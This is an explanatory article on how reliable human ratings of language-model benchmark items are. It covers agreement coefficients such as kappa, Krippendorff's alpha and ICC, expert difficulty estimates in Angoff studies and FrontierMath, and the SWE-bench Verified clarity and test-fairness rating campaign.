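# How reliable are human ratings of test items in language-model benchmarks?

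## What is rated, and how agreement between raters is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items (questions, tasks or scenarios) on which researchers compare language models. Benchmark builders often ask human raters to judge the items themselves, for example how hard a question is, how clearly a task is described, or how ambiguous or realistic a scenario is. Raters usually answer on a scale of three to six ordered levels, and the builders use the answers to decide which items to keep and how to break down the results. How far those decisions can be trusted depends on whether other raters would have given the same answers and whether the answers are right.

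SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, is a typical case. Each item is a real problem report, or issue, from an open-source Python project. A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and must write a change that passes a set of hidden tests. In one issue, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user noticed that a function accepts a setting named "copy" and then ignores it. The user pointed to two lines of code and asked whether they had missed something.

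OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out four levels for software developers to use in rating how well specified an issue is. At level 0, it is clear what a successful solution requires. At level 1, some details are missing, but there is a sensible interpretation. At level 2, the issue is vague and it is unclear what a solution would look like. At level 3, a developer could hardly understand the request without more information. The instructions use the scikit-learn issue as their example of level 2. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a reader cannot tell whether the ignored setting is a mistake or intended. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a deprecation warning in one exact wording, which the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion that the model never sees.

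Ratings like this one serve mainly to filter items. OpenAI discarded any task that at least one of three annotators had rated 2 or 3. Researchers also use ratings to split results by difficulty. The same annotators estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, and OpenAI used these estimates to form an easy subset of 196 tasks (under 15 minutes) and a hard subset of 45 (over an hour).

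A more ambitious use of ratings is to explain why models fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to determine whether failed attempts reflected the limits of the models or faults in the tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. Five engineers then reviewed each suspect task and gave it a label and a severity rating. Their review identified 249 tasks, about a third of the benchmark, as broken. If the engineers were right, failing one of those tasks is poor evidence that a model cannot program.

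### Agreement, reliability, calibration and validity

Clarity, difficulty, ambiguity and realism are item properties, which describe the item itself rather than the quality of a model's answer to it. People rate them on ordinal scales, whose levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. On the clarity scale above, the step from "some blanks to fill in" to "vague" may well be larger than the step below it. The rubric is the written description of what each level means, and OpenAI's includes an example issue for every level.

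Four other terms are easy to confuse. Agreement is how close different raters' scores for the same item are to each other. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters or chance. Calibration is whether a given score, such as a 2, means the same amount of the property for every rater, and whether it matches an outside measure where one exists. Validity is whether the ratings measure the property they are supposed to measure. For example, raters who judge clarity by the length of the text could be perfectly consistent, but their ratings would measure length rather than clarity.

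Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose three tasks have true unclarity levels of 0, 1 and 2, and Ana and Bo both rate them 1, 2 and 3. Their ratings match, but every rating is one point too high. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, gives the similar example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are reliable but inaccurate. Only comparing the ratings with an outside standard would expose the error, because any added raters who shared Ana's habit would make the same one.

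Cem rates the same tasks 0, 1 and 2, each one level below Ana's rating. They put the tasks in the same order but never give the same rating. A rater's consistent tendency to rate higher or lower than others is called rater severity, and statistical models can estimate and correct for it. The same task is the least clear in both sets of ratings, but a benchmark builder who discards every task rated 2 or above would remove two tasks using Ana's ratings and only one using Cem's.

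### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which both raters gave the same level. It can be high by chance, especially when one level is much more common than the others. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found that the human reviewers' judgments overlapped with the categories from its automated pipeline in 74% of cases. Without knowing how often each category came up, a reader cannot tell how much of that overlap would be expected by chance.

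Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the part of the agreement that chance would produce. With Po for the observed share of agreement and Pe for the share expected by chance,

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the sum, over all levels, of one rater's frequency of using that level times the other rater's. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

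For example, two raters might check 100 items for faults. Both flag the same 5 items, each flags 5 more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 85.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Percent agreement is 90%, and each rater flags 10% of the items. Two people who each flagged 10% at random would agree on 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82 of the items. Kappa is the raters' improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

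The same number of disagreements would have given a much higher kappa if faults had been common. If both raters had flagged 45 items, neither had flagged another 45, and they had still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show this effect with veterinary data. Two examiners judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs ruled the animals out for breeding, and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18 because almost all the dogs passed. The researchers then rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, keeping the seven disagreements, and kappa rose to 0.77.

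Statisticians differ on whether this is a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* presents the case against kappa. If two experts pass 85 items because the items are sound, the formula still attributes most of that agreement to chance, since its estimate of chance agreement depends only on how often each rater uses each level. It also assumes that raters always guess, which no real rater does.

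The low value does, however, reflect real disagreement about which items to flag. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each category. In the example of the 100 items, agreement on passing items is 2 × 85 / (2 × 85 + 5 + 5), or 94%, while agreement on flagged items is 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 5 + 5), or 50%. A benchmark builder who wants to remove faulty items cares mostly about the 50%, which percent agreement alone does not show.

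### Giving credit for near misses

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so a 0 against a 1 costs as much as a 0 against a 3. On an ordinal scale that throws information away. Weighted kappa multiplies every disagreement by a weight w that grows with the distance between the two levels:

κw = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × share expected by chance)

The sums run over all pairs of levels. The weight is usually the distance between the two levels (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights). With quadratic weights, a disagreement between 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between 0 and 1.

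Both versions of Cohen's coefficient need two raters who have scored the same items. Rating campaigns seldom look like that. More often a large pool of raters works through the items, and each person sees only some of them. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, can handle any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

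α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement, the average squared distance between ratings of the same item, and De is the expected disagreement, the average squared distance between ratings paired up without regard to the item they belong to. If raters differ on one and the same item as much as they do on two items picked at random, Do equals De and alpha is 0.

One of Krippendorff's examples is small enough to follow by hand. Two observers sort ten items into 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Among their 20 ratings there are 14 zeros and 6 ones. With four disagreements, alpha works out as 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or 0.095. Agreement on 60% of the items is thus barely better than chance. (For the 100 flagged and passed items above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.)

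When a scale has more than two levels, the user of alpha has to choose how to measure the distance between them. The nominal version treats any two different levels as equally far apart. The interval version uses the numerical difference between levels, which assumes that all steps are equal. The ordinal version avoids that assumption by counting the ratings that lie between two levels, plus half of the ratings at each of the two. The distance from 1 to 2 therefore depends on how often raters used those levels in the data, and it can differ between benchmarks that use the same rubric. For one set of ratings by four observers, with 7 of 48 values missing, Krippendorff obtains an alpha of 0.743 with the nominal version, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval.

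A weighted coefficient gives credit for near misses, which suits some uses of ratings better than others. If the ratings are used to split results into easy and hard items, it matters little when one rater says 1 and another says 2. But if a filter discards every item rated 2 or above, the same disagreement determines whether the item stays, and a weighted coefficient still counts it among the mildest. Kappa calculated on the keep-or-discard decision is more informative for such a filter.

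### Reliability as a share of variance

Reliability, as defined above, calls for a different calculation. It starts by treating each rating as a sum of parts:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The item effect is how far the item lies above or below the average item. The rater effect is severity. The residual holds everything else, including a rater's particular reaction to a particular item and plain carelessness, which nobody can tell apart when each rater scores each item once. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share that belongs to the items:

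ICC = V(item) / [V(item) + V(rater) + V(residual)]

This is the absolute-agreement form, in which differences in severity count as error. If only the order of the items matters, one leaves V(rater) out of the denominator and obtains the consistency form. For Ana and Cem, V(item) is 1, V(rater) is 0.5 and V(residual) is 0, so their ICC is 0.67 for agreement and 1.00 for consistency. Between them, the coefficients give six different values for this pair of raters:

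| Coefficient | Ana (1, 2, 3) and Cem (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.55 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.67 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |

None of these is a miscalculation. Each number treats the constant gap of one level differently, from total failure to no error at all.

The coefficients are also closely related. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that quadratic-weighted kappa estimates an ICC, and the article on the R package *krippendorffsalpha* derives alpha, computed with squared differences, from a variance model with only an item effect and an error term. That model has no separate term for rater severity, so differences in severity count as error.

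*Intraclass correlations* (1979) distinguishes six forms of the ICC for n items and k judges. Which form fits depends on who rated what and how the ratings will be used. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark object that existing guidelines leave out incomplete designs, in which the raters partly vary from item to item. Benchmark campaigns often have this design. Differences in rater severity then affect even the ranking of items, because an item rated by three strict raters will look worse than an equally good item rated by three lenient ones.

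A further distinction is between the reliability of one rating and that of an average. If the final label is the mean of n ratings, the error variance shrinks to one nth of its size:

ICC(n) = V(item) / [V(item) + V(error) / n]

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021), a study of how reviewers score grant proposals, illustrates how much averaging can raise reliability. In a sample of 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the ICC was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. Both figures describe the same reviewers, so anyone comparing benchmarks has to check whether each reports the ICC for a single rater or for an average. The formula holds only for means, so it does not apply to a label like OpenAI's, which is the most severe of three ratings and can depend on one person's judgment. Averaging also does not reduce an error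 that all the raters share.

### Why similar items make raters look worse

Because the ICC is a share of the total variance, it depends on the items as much as on the raters. Suppose a mixed set of tasks has an item variance of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.4, which gives an ICC of 0.60. The same raters then score tasks that are about equally clear, and they are just as careful as before. The error variance is still 0.4, but the item variance is only 0.1, so the ICC drops to 0.20.

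Erosheva and colleagues ranked the grant proposals by average score and recalculated the ICC for only the best ones. When they included less than about the top 70% of proposals, the estimate fell to zero or almost zero, both in the NIH sample and in a smaller set of 72 proposals with an overall ICC of 0.37. They were responding to an earlier mock review of 25 funded proposals, all of high quality, which had produced an estimate of exactly zero. Others had cited that review as a sign that peer review is wholly arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues add that with only two or three raters per item, the usual estimation methods can return zero even when real differences exist.

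The drop in their analysis is steeper than it would otherwise be because they selected the top proposals by the same scores whose reliability they then measured. Some proposals dropped out only because their reviewers were harsh, and the remaining average scores varied less than the proposals' true quality did. Benchmark builders who filter items by rating and then calculate agreement only on the items they kept are doing the same thing, and can expect a low figure that is a poor measure of their raters' reliability. Calculating agreement on the full pool of candidate items gives a fairer figure.

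A wide range of items has the opposite effect and raises the ICC. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, Zhang (2026) had nine experts rate 60 answers to health questions from three sources: a specialised chatbot, a general one and standard educational texts. The experts rated answers, but the ICC is calculated the same way for test items. It was 0.93 across all 60 answers and lower within the 20 answers from any one source, because the large differences between the sources no longer contributed. Zhang therefore drew conclusions about the sources and treated comparisons of individual answers as descriptive only. Similarly, when questions run from school arithmetic to research mathematics, raters can reach an excellent ICC for difficulty even if they cannot rank the research questions by difficulty.

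The problem with rare categories is a special case of this. When 90 of 100 items pass, most items have the same value on the scale, so there is little variation for the raters to agree on.

### Customary thresholds

The cut-offs that researchers cite most often for alpha come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, the field for which he developed the measure. Under these cut-offs, data with an alpha of 0.80 or more are reliable, data between about 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and data below that range are too unreliable to use.

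These thresholds are conventions. No calculation shows that a benchmark becomes sound at 0.80, and other authors have set different thresholds. A value of 0.65 is "substantial" under Landis and Koch's 1977 scheme, which was devised for kappa, and "good" under Cicchetti's scheme for psychological assessment, which Erosheva and colleagues use and describe as a rule of thumb. The same value is too low for even tentative use under Krippendorff's standard.

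The verdict can depend even more on the choice of coefficient. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, applied 20 coefficients to four data sets, leaving out those that did not fit the data. In one artificial set, four raters scored the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies on a scale from 1 to 6. The results ranged from 0.04 to 0.92, or from "slight" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's labels. Even among the coefficients meant for numerical scales, alpha was 0.10 and Finn's coefficient was 0.92. Much of this gap probably arises because the raters used only levels 2 to 5. Alpha compares their disagreements with the narrow spread of the ratings they gave, while Finn's coefficient compares them with the much wider spread that would result from picking levels at random from the whole scale.

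A sensible threshold also depends on what the ratings are for. A benchmark builder with thousands of candidate items can tolerate a good deal of disagreement between raters, as long as the errors mostly remove sound items and seldom let faulty ones through. Someone who wants to claim that models fail on certain items because the items are ambiguous needs closer agreement, since every mislabelled item makes the comparison between ambiguous and clear items less reliable.

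## Experts' estimates of question difficulty, from school exams to FrontierMath

Difficulty is the easiest item property to check against an outside measure. Once enough people have answered a question, the share who got it right shows how hard it was for them. Researchers in educational testing have compared experts' estimates with test-takers' results since at least the 1950s. Many of these studies concern the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971.

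### The Angoff method

Exam boards use the Angoff method to decide how many marks a candidate needs to pass. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* gives British tests for doctors who trained abroad and Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam as examples.

The judges are subject experts. They first picture a borderline candidate, someone who knows only just enough to pass. At the meetings studied in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (Novaković, 2008), the chairperson described this candidate as a student who would pass on a good day and fail on a bad one. Each judge then works alone through the test, estimating the percentage of borderline candidates who would answer each question correctly. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains that judges who struggle with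 this can imagine 100 such students.

In many versions, the judges then meet to discuss the questions one by one, often with data on the percentage of real candidates who got each question right, and estimate again. The exam board averages the judges' final estimates for each question and adds up the averages. If the averages were 80%, 60% and 40% on a three-question test, the pass mark would be 1.8 out of 3.

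The method therefore needs estimates that are right in absolute terms. If every judge is ten percentage points too optimistic about every question, the pass mark ends up too high by a tenth of the available marks.

### How close the estimates come

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested the Angoff method's central assumption under favourable conditions, since their judges knew the candidates personally. They asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers made estimates for all their students and for the borderline group, which is the group the Angoff method asks about. Their estimates were more accurate for the students as a whole, but Impara and Plake did not find high accuracy in either case.

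In a later review, *Conclusions about frequently studied modified Angoff standard-setting topics*, Brandon (2004) was reasonably confident that judges rank questions in roughly the order of their real difficulty. Their estimates of how difficult each question is, however, probably stray from the real values too often and in inconsistent ways, which makes the errors harder to correct than a constant one. Brandon also warned that much of the research was too weak for firm conclusions.

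Some errors in judging how hard questions are follow a pattern. According to *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020), judges tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy questions and underestimate the difficulty of hard ones, so their estimates bunch together. Judges can also overestimate how well students will do overall. Novaković's seven judges recommended a pass mark of 21 out of 27 for a test on which earlier students' results implied a pass mark of 18.

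Experts also misjudge difficulty on coarse scales like those in benchmarks. In *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, experts labelled 119 questions from a medical test as easy, medium or difficult. Questions with harder labels were harder on average, but the labels matched the students' results for only 54% of the questions, and 34% were easier than the experts had expected. The experts labelled 16 questions difficult, but the students' results showed only one difficult question in the whole test.

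Experts are also far from perfect at ordering questions by difficulty. Bramley gives 0.6 as a representative correlation between estimated and real difficulty in Angoff studies. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining*, looked at a method in which judges see two questions at a time and say only which is harder. A statistical model then turns their choices into a single scale. For six mathematics papers from the GCSE, an exam for English pupils aged about 16, the scale's correlation with real difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. More than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper, so the real difficulties were well established.

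For comparison, Benton calculated how well the marks of a few randomly chosen candidates would have predicted the results of all candidates. In most cases the experts' judgements were about as informative as the marks of a single candidate. The marks of five candidates were almost certain to be a better predictor than the experts' judgements.

Other studies have reported correlations of around 0.8. Benton argues that much of the difference comes from the questions. A correlation, like the ICC, rises when the items cover a wider range. Benton therefore also worked out how far a prediction based on the judgements would typically miss a question's real score, in percentage points:

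| Test, year of study | Correlation | Spread of real scores (SD) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School admissions, arithmetic, 1952 | 0.84 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| SAT mathematics, 2014 | 0.79 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| Road haulage and passenger transport, 2009 | 0.18 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The typical error was larger in the SAT study than in the road haulage study, even though the SAT study looks like a success and the other like a failure. On the six GCSE papers, the typical error was about 20 points. Ignoring the experts and predicting the average score for every question would have given an error of about 22 points.

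Experts' errors on single questions only partly cancel out over a whole test. Benton randomly split one of the papers into two halves 100 times. In 28 of the splits, the half the experts had judged harder was actually easier.

Disagreement between judges is only part of the explanation. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten lecturers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates rated 120 exam questions. They had two hours of training and knew the students' earlier grades, but their individual ratings were unreliable. One lecturer's estimates averaged 59% and another's 81%, and real differences between questions made up only 18% of the variance in the ratings. Averaging over all ten lecturers raised the reliability to 0.74, using a measure of consistency that ignores how strict or lenient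 each lecturer was overall.

The averaged estimates nevertheless correlated at only 0.44 with the results of the 73 students who took the exam. Random error in the ratings cannot explain so low a correlation, because a measure can correlate with something else as highly as the square root of its reliability, which here is 0.86. The lecturers seem to have shared a view of what makes a question hard that the students' results only partly supported. Some of the gap may also arise because the lecturers were thinking of borderline students, while the results cover the whole class.

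### Training, discussion and feedback

Training alone has a poor record of making raters accurate. *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (1981), a study of an American test of written English, concluded that raters were far from highly accurate even after extended training. They also could not identify what made questions difficult.

Novaković compared the effect of discussion with that of seeing real results. Seven judges rated two tests for fitness instructors and attended a meeting about each. At the meeting on the first test, they only discussed the questions, and the correlation between their estimates and borderline students' results fell from 0.23 before the meeting to 0.19 after it. At the meeting on the second test, they also saw how many candidates had answered each question correctly, and the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79.

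The improvement is real but less impressive than it looks, because the judges saw figures from the same group of candidates whose results Novaković then used to check the estimates. A judge could do better simply by moving towards those figures. Anyone who already has results for a question also has little need for an expert's estimate of its difficulty.

Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave judges a rating scale whose levels were illustrated by other questions with known pass rates. The judges' average ratings correlated with actual difficulty at 0.65 to 0.73, which is higher than is typical in Angoff studies, but the study had no control group, so it is hard to tell whether the scale caused the improvement. Benchmark builders could similarly illustrate each level of a rubric with items that people or models have already attempted.

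### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI applied expert ratings to much harder questions. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, which Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The difficulty ratings cover the background knowledge a problem requires, the creativity needed to find the key idea, and the work of executing the solution.

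For each FrontierMath problem, mathematicians other than the author checked that it was correct and unambiguous and assessed its difficulty rating. Besiroglu and colleagues do not report how closely these reviewers agreed on difficulty, but they report that a second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20.

That estimate proved far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a corrected version followed a month later, addressing errors in 42% of problems. If expert reviewers can overlook that many faults, their approval of a difficulty rating is weak evidence that the rating is right. Faulty problems also distort any later check of the ratings, because a problem with a wrong official answer will look extremely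 hard for models even if it is easy.

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Whether models' results followed this order depended on the model and on the test conditions:

- In early 2025 Epoch AI found that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, solved Tier 1 problems much more often than those in Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI, which probably gave the model more computing time and better tools, reported 32% for the whole benchmark and 28% for Tier 3, so the hardest tier at that time was barely harder than the rest.
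- Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% of Tier 4, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records. These scores come from the uncorrected version. Errors affected a similar share of problems in both sets (43% and 38%), so they probably do not explain the gap.
- On the corrected Tier 4, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% for the model of that name, which on the 41 non-public problems amounts to all but one. Claude Fable 5 reached 87.8%.

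When the best models score this high, the tiers can hardly separate easier from harder problems for them, though the ratings may still accurately reflect how hard the problems are for mathematicians.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on o3-mini's scores by a former International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) medallist, shows that difficulty ratings can badly mislead people about models. When OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of FrontierMath, the benchmark's lead mathematician expected the model to easily win a gold medal at the IMO. The essayist then tried o3-mini, which had a similar FrontierMath score, and could not get it to solve a single recent IMO problem.

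### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Several studies have compared the two kinds of difficulty directly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated how hard benchmark questions are for language models using item response theory, a family of statistical methods that infers each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On most datasets, these estimates had little or no positive correlation with several human-based measures of difficulty. The correlations were weak for the school science questions of the ARC benchmark, and mostly around zero or negative for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge.

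Human ratings of difficulty match models' performance better in competition mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between human ratings of problems and models' average accuracy, so models tended to do worse on problems rated as harder, but with many exceptions. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), the median difficulty for models generally rose with the five human-assigned levels of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with exceptions in geometry and algebra. Difficulty also varied more between problems at the higher levels.

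Human difficulty levels match model performance best when the levels are far apart. *FATE* (2025) contains two sets of advanced algebra problems on which human participants scored 73% and 21%, and models showed a similar drop. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI placed problems from school competitions on a scale from 2 to 9. The best public models solved over 95% of problems rated 5 or below, GPT-5 solved 69% of those rated 6, and no model solved either of the two rated 9. This looks like the range effect that Benton described.

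Even better raters would predict model performance imperfectly, because human performance is itself an imperfect guide to it. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on the same text-comparison and classification tasks and found a correlation of 0.52 between their results across 19 combinations of task and language. The figure is uncertain because there are so few data points, and it applies to whole tasks rather than single questions. If expert ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with human results, and human results had one of 0.5 with model results, the ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with model results, unless they reflected something about models that human results do not.

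Difficulty depends on who is answering. Angoff judges at least have a definite group of candidates in mind. A mathematician who rates a problem as hard is thinking of obstacles for mathematicians, such as unfamiliar background, long calculations or lack of time, and a model may not face them. The essay on FrontierMath gives the example of the AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers. The main idea behind an AIME problem is usually obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar ones, and the challenge is to finish the calculation correctly in about 12 minutes, which suits a model well. Wide reading can also remove the difficulty of a research problem. A reader's comment on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* mentions a Tier 4 problem for which the model found a shortcut in a 2011 preprint.

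Models can also fail problems that experts consider easy. The essayist repeatedly gave o3-mini a competition problem for Hungarian school students about a grasshopper that jumps along the number line, and the model got it wrong every time. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath called the problem easy and very standard. Even if two mathematicians rated all these problems identically, their agreement would show only that they share a view of how hard the problems are for people.

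### When expert ratings are still useful

The strongest argument for expert ratings is that they are available before anyone has taken the test. Trying out exam questions on students takes up school time and risks a leak, so exam boards keep returning to expert judgement despite its poor record. Trials predict difficulty much better where they are possible. England's testing agency tries out its primary school questions on about a thousand pupils, and Benton reports that for one mathematics test, question difficulties in the trial correlated at 0.976 with those in the real exam.

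Benchmark builders can run trials more easily, because a few existing models can attempt every item at modest cost. But trials can't rank items that none of the models can solve. In November 2024, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of FrontierMath, so their results could not show which of the remaining problems were harder, and expert judgement was the only way to rank them. Once models began to solve some of the problems, Epoch AI could have used the results to correct the ratings, much as exam boards show pass rates to Angoff judges.

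Human ratings also describe what a model has achieved in terms that people understand. Calling a solved problem "research-level" is more informative than reporting that 40% of models solved it. Estimates of how long a task would take a person, or rubrics that list the knowledge and reasoning it requires, serve the same purpose. Ratings used this way need to describe accurately what the item demands of people, and the exam studies suggest checking them against the performance of at least a few people who have attempted it.

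## Clarity and fairness ratings of coding tasks in SWE-bench

Benchmark builders have to rely largely on judgement to decide whether task descriptions are clear and tests are fair, because they have no equivalent of the exam results that show which questions are hard. OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench is the best-documented case because OpenAI released every individual rating. This let other researchers measure how far the raters agreed, and several teams have since re-examined the tasks that passed.

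### The 2024 campaign

OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to rate 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, and three developers rated each task. They did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to get to know the code. Applicants had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled carefully, and they received detailed feedback on their answers.

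OpenAI told the developers to judge the description from its text alone, without following links or reading the discussion below the issue, since a model would have access to neither. The developers then studied the project's original fix and the tests that came with it, and judged whether every reasonable solution would pass. They had to explain each rating in at least 100 characters.

| Level | Description of the problem | Tests |
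|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a successful solution requires | Cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some blanks to fill in, but a sensible interpretation exists | Cover most correct solutions, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with room for ambiguity | May miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

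The scikit-learn issue about the ignored "copy" setting is also the official example of level 3 tests.

A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed, so the boundary that matters is between levels 1 and 2. On the test scale, this boundary separates tests that reject unusual solutions from tests that reject reasonable ones. Suppose a developer rating a task thinks of a fix that returns an empty list where the tests expect an error. Whether the task stays depends on how natural that fix seems to the developer.

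The developers were to estimate how long each task would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. They chose from four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. If the description was too vague to work from, they were to assume that someone had clarified what was needed. They could also flag any other major problem, and they rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5.

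OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings on each scale because a rater can easily overlook a problem. Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an inadequate description and 61.1% had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other major problems. It kept as many of the longer tasks as possible from the roughly 540 that remained, drew the rest at random to reach 500, and published the set as SWE-bench Verified.

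Filtering for fairness also made the benchmark easier, because it removed a larger share of the long tasks. The developers had estimated that about 22% of the original tasks, or some 377, would take over an hour. Only 45 of these reached the final set, about one in eight, compared with more than one in three of the shorter tasks. This is probably because a larger change gives the tests more details to depend on. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reanalyses the released ratings, reports that the original fix averaged 78 lines of code where all three developers rejected the tests and 14 lines where all three accepted them.

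The length of the original fixes gives the time estimates some support. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, found that the fix changed an average of 5 lines for tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 14 lines for those of up to an hour and 50 lines for those of one to four hours. But the developers had seen the fix before they estimated the time, and the rubric's example for the top level mentions changing more than 100 lines, so the estimates were partly based on the length of the fix.

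Models did much better on the filtered set, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of its tasks, compared with 16% of those in the original benchmark. OpenAI also compared tasks with the same time estimate and found that scores rose within each category, most clearly in the two easiest. Removing long tasks alone would not have raised scores within categories, so the raters identified something else that stopped models from succeeding. The comparison does not show how many sound tasks OpenAI removed along with the faulty ones.

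### How far the developers agreed

In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) reduced each released rating to the keep-or-discard decision and then calculated Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.41 for tests. For descriptions, the paper gives 0.24 in its introduction and 0.21 in a later section, without explaining the difference. All three values are far below 0.67, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions.

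The developers agreed more often than these values suggest. The counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* imply that two developers who rated the same task reached the same verdict on its description 77% of the time and on its tests 72% of the time. Alpha is still lower for descriptions because the developers flagged far fewer of them, so more agreement would be expected by chance. Oliva and colleagues preferred alpha to kappa partly because they believed it handles this imbalance better, but the two coefficients were almost the same in the example of the 100 flagged and passed items.

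Oliva and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 840 tasks from a similar collection called SWE-Gym. Their seven raters were software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's ratings and explanations, and met daily to settle unclear cases. Over the next seven weeks, two of them rated each task, and the team met at least once a week to discuss disagreements. The work took about 882 hours, or slightly more than an hour per task.

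Agreement was no better than in OpenAI's campaign. The weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for descriptions and from −0.01 to 0.39 for tests, well below 0.67. Oliva and colleagues attribute this partly to the raters' continuing disagreement about what counts as a well-specified issue or an adequate test, and partly to their limited knowledge of the projects. Agreement on tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a project the team had already discussed in depth, and lowest in the fourth week, when they worked on the unfamiliar project SQLGlot.

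The familiarity explanation makes sense for ratings of tests, since a rater has to know the code to judge which other solutions would be reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Each weekly figure is based on about 120 tasks, and alpha can also change when the mix of tasks changes. The team was also working to tight deadlines, and all of its raters reported burnout. A less hurried team might have agreed more closely, but the raters' experience, training and regular discussion were not enough to produce close agreement.

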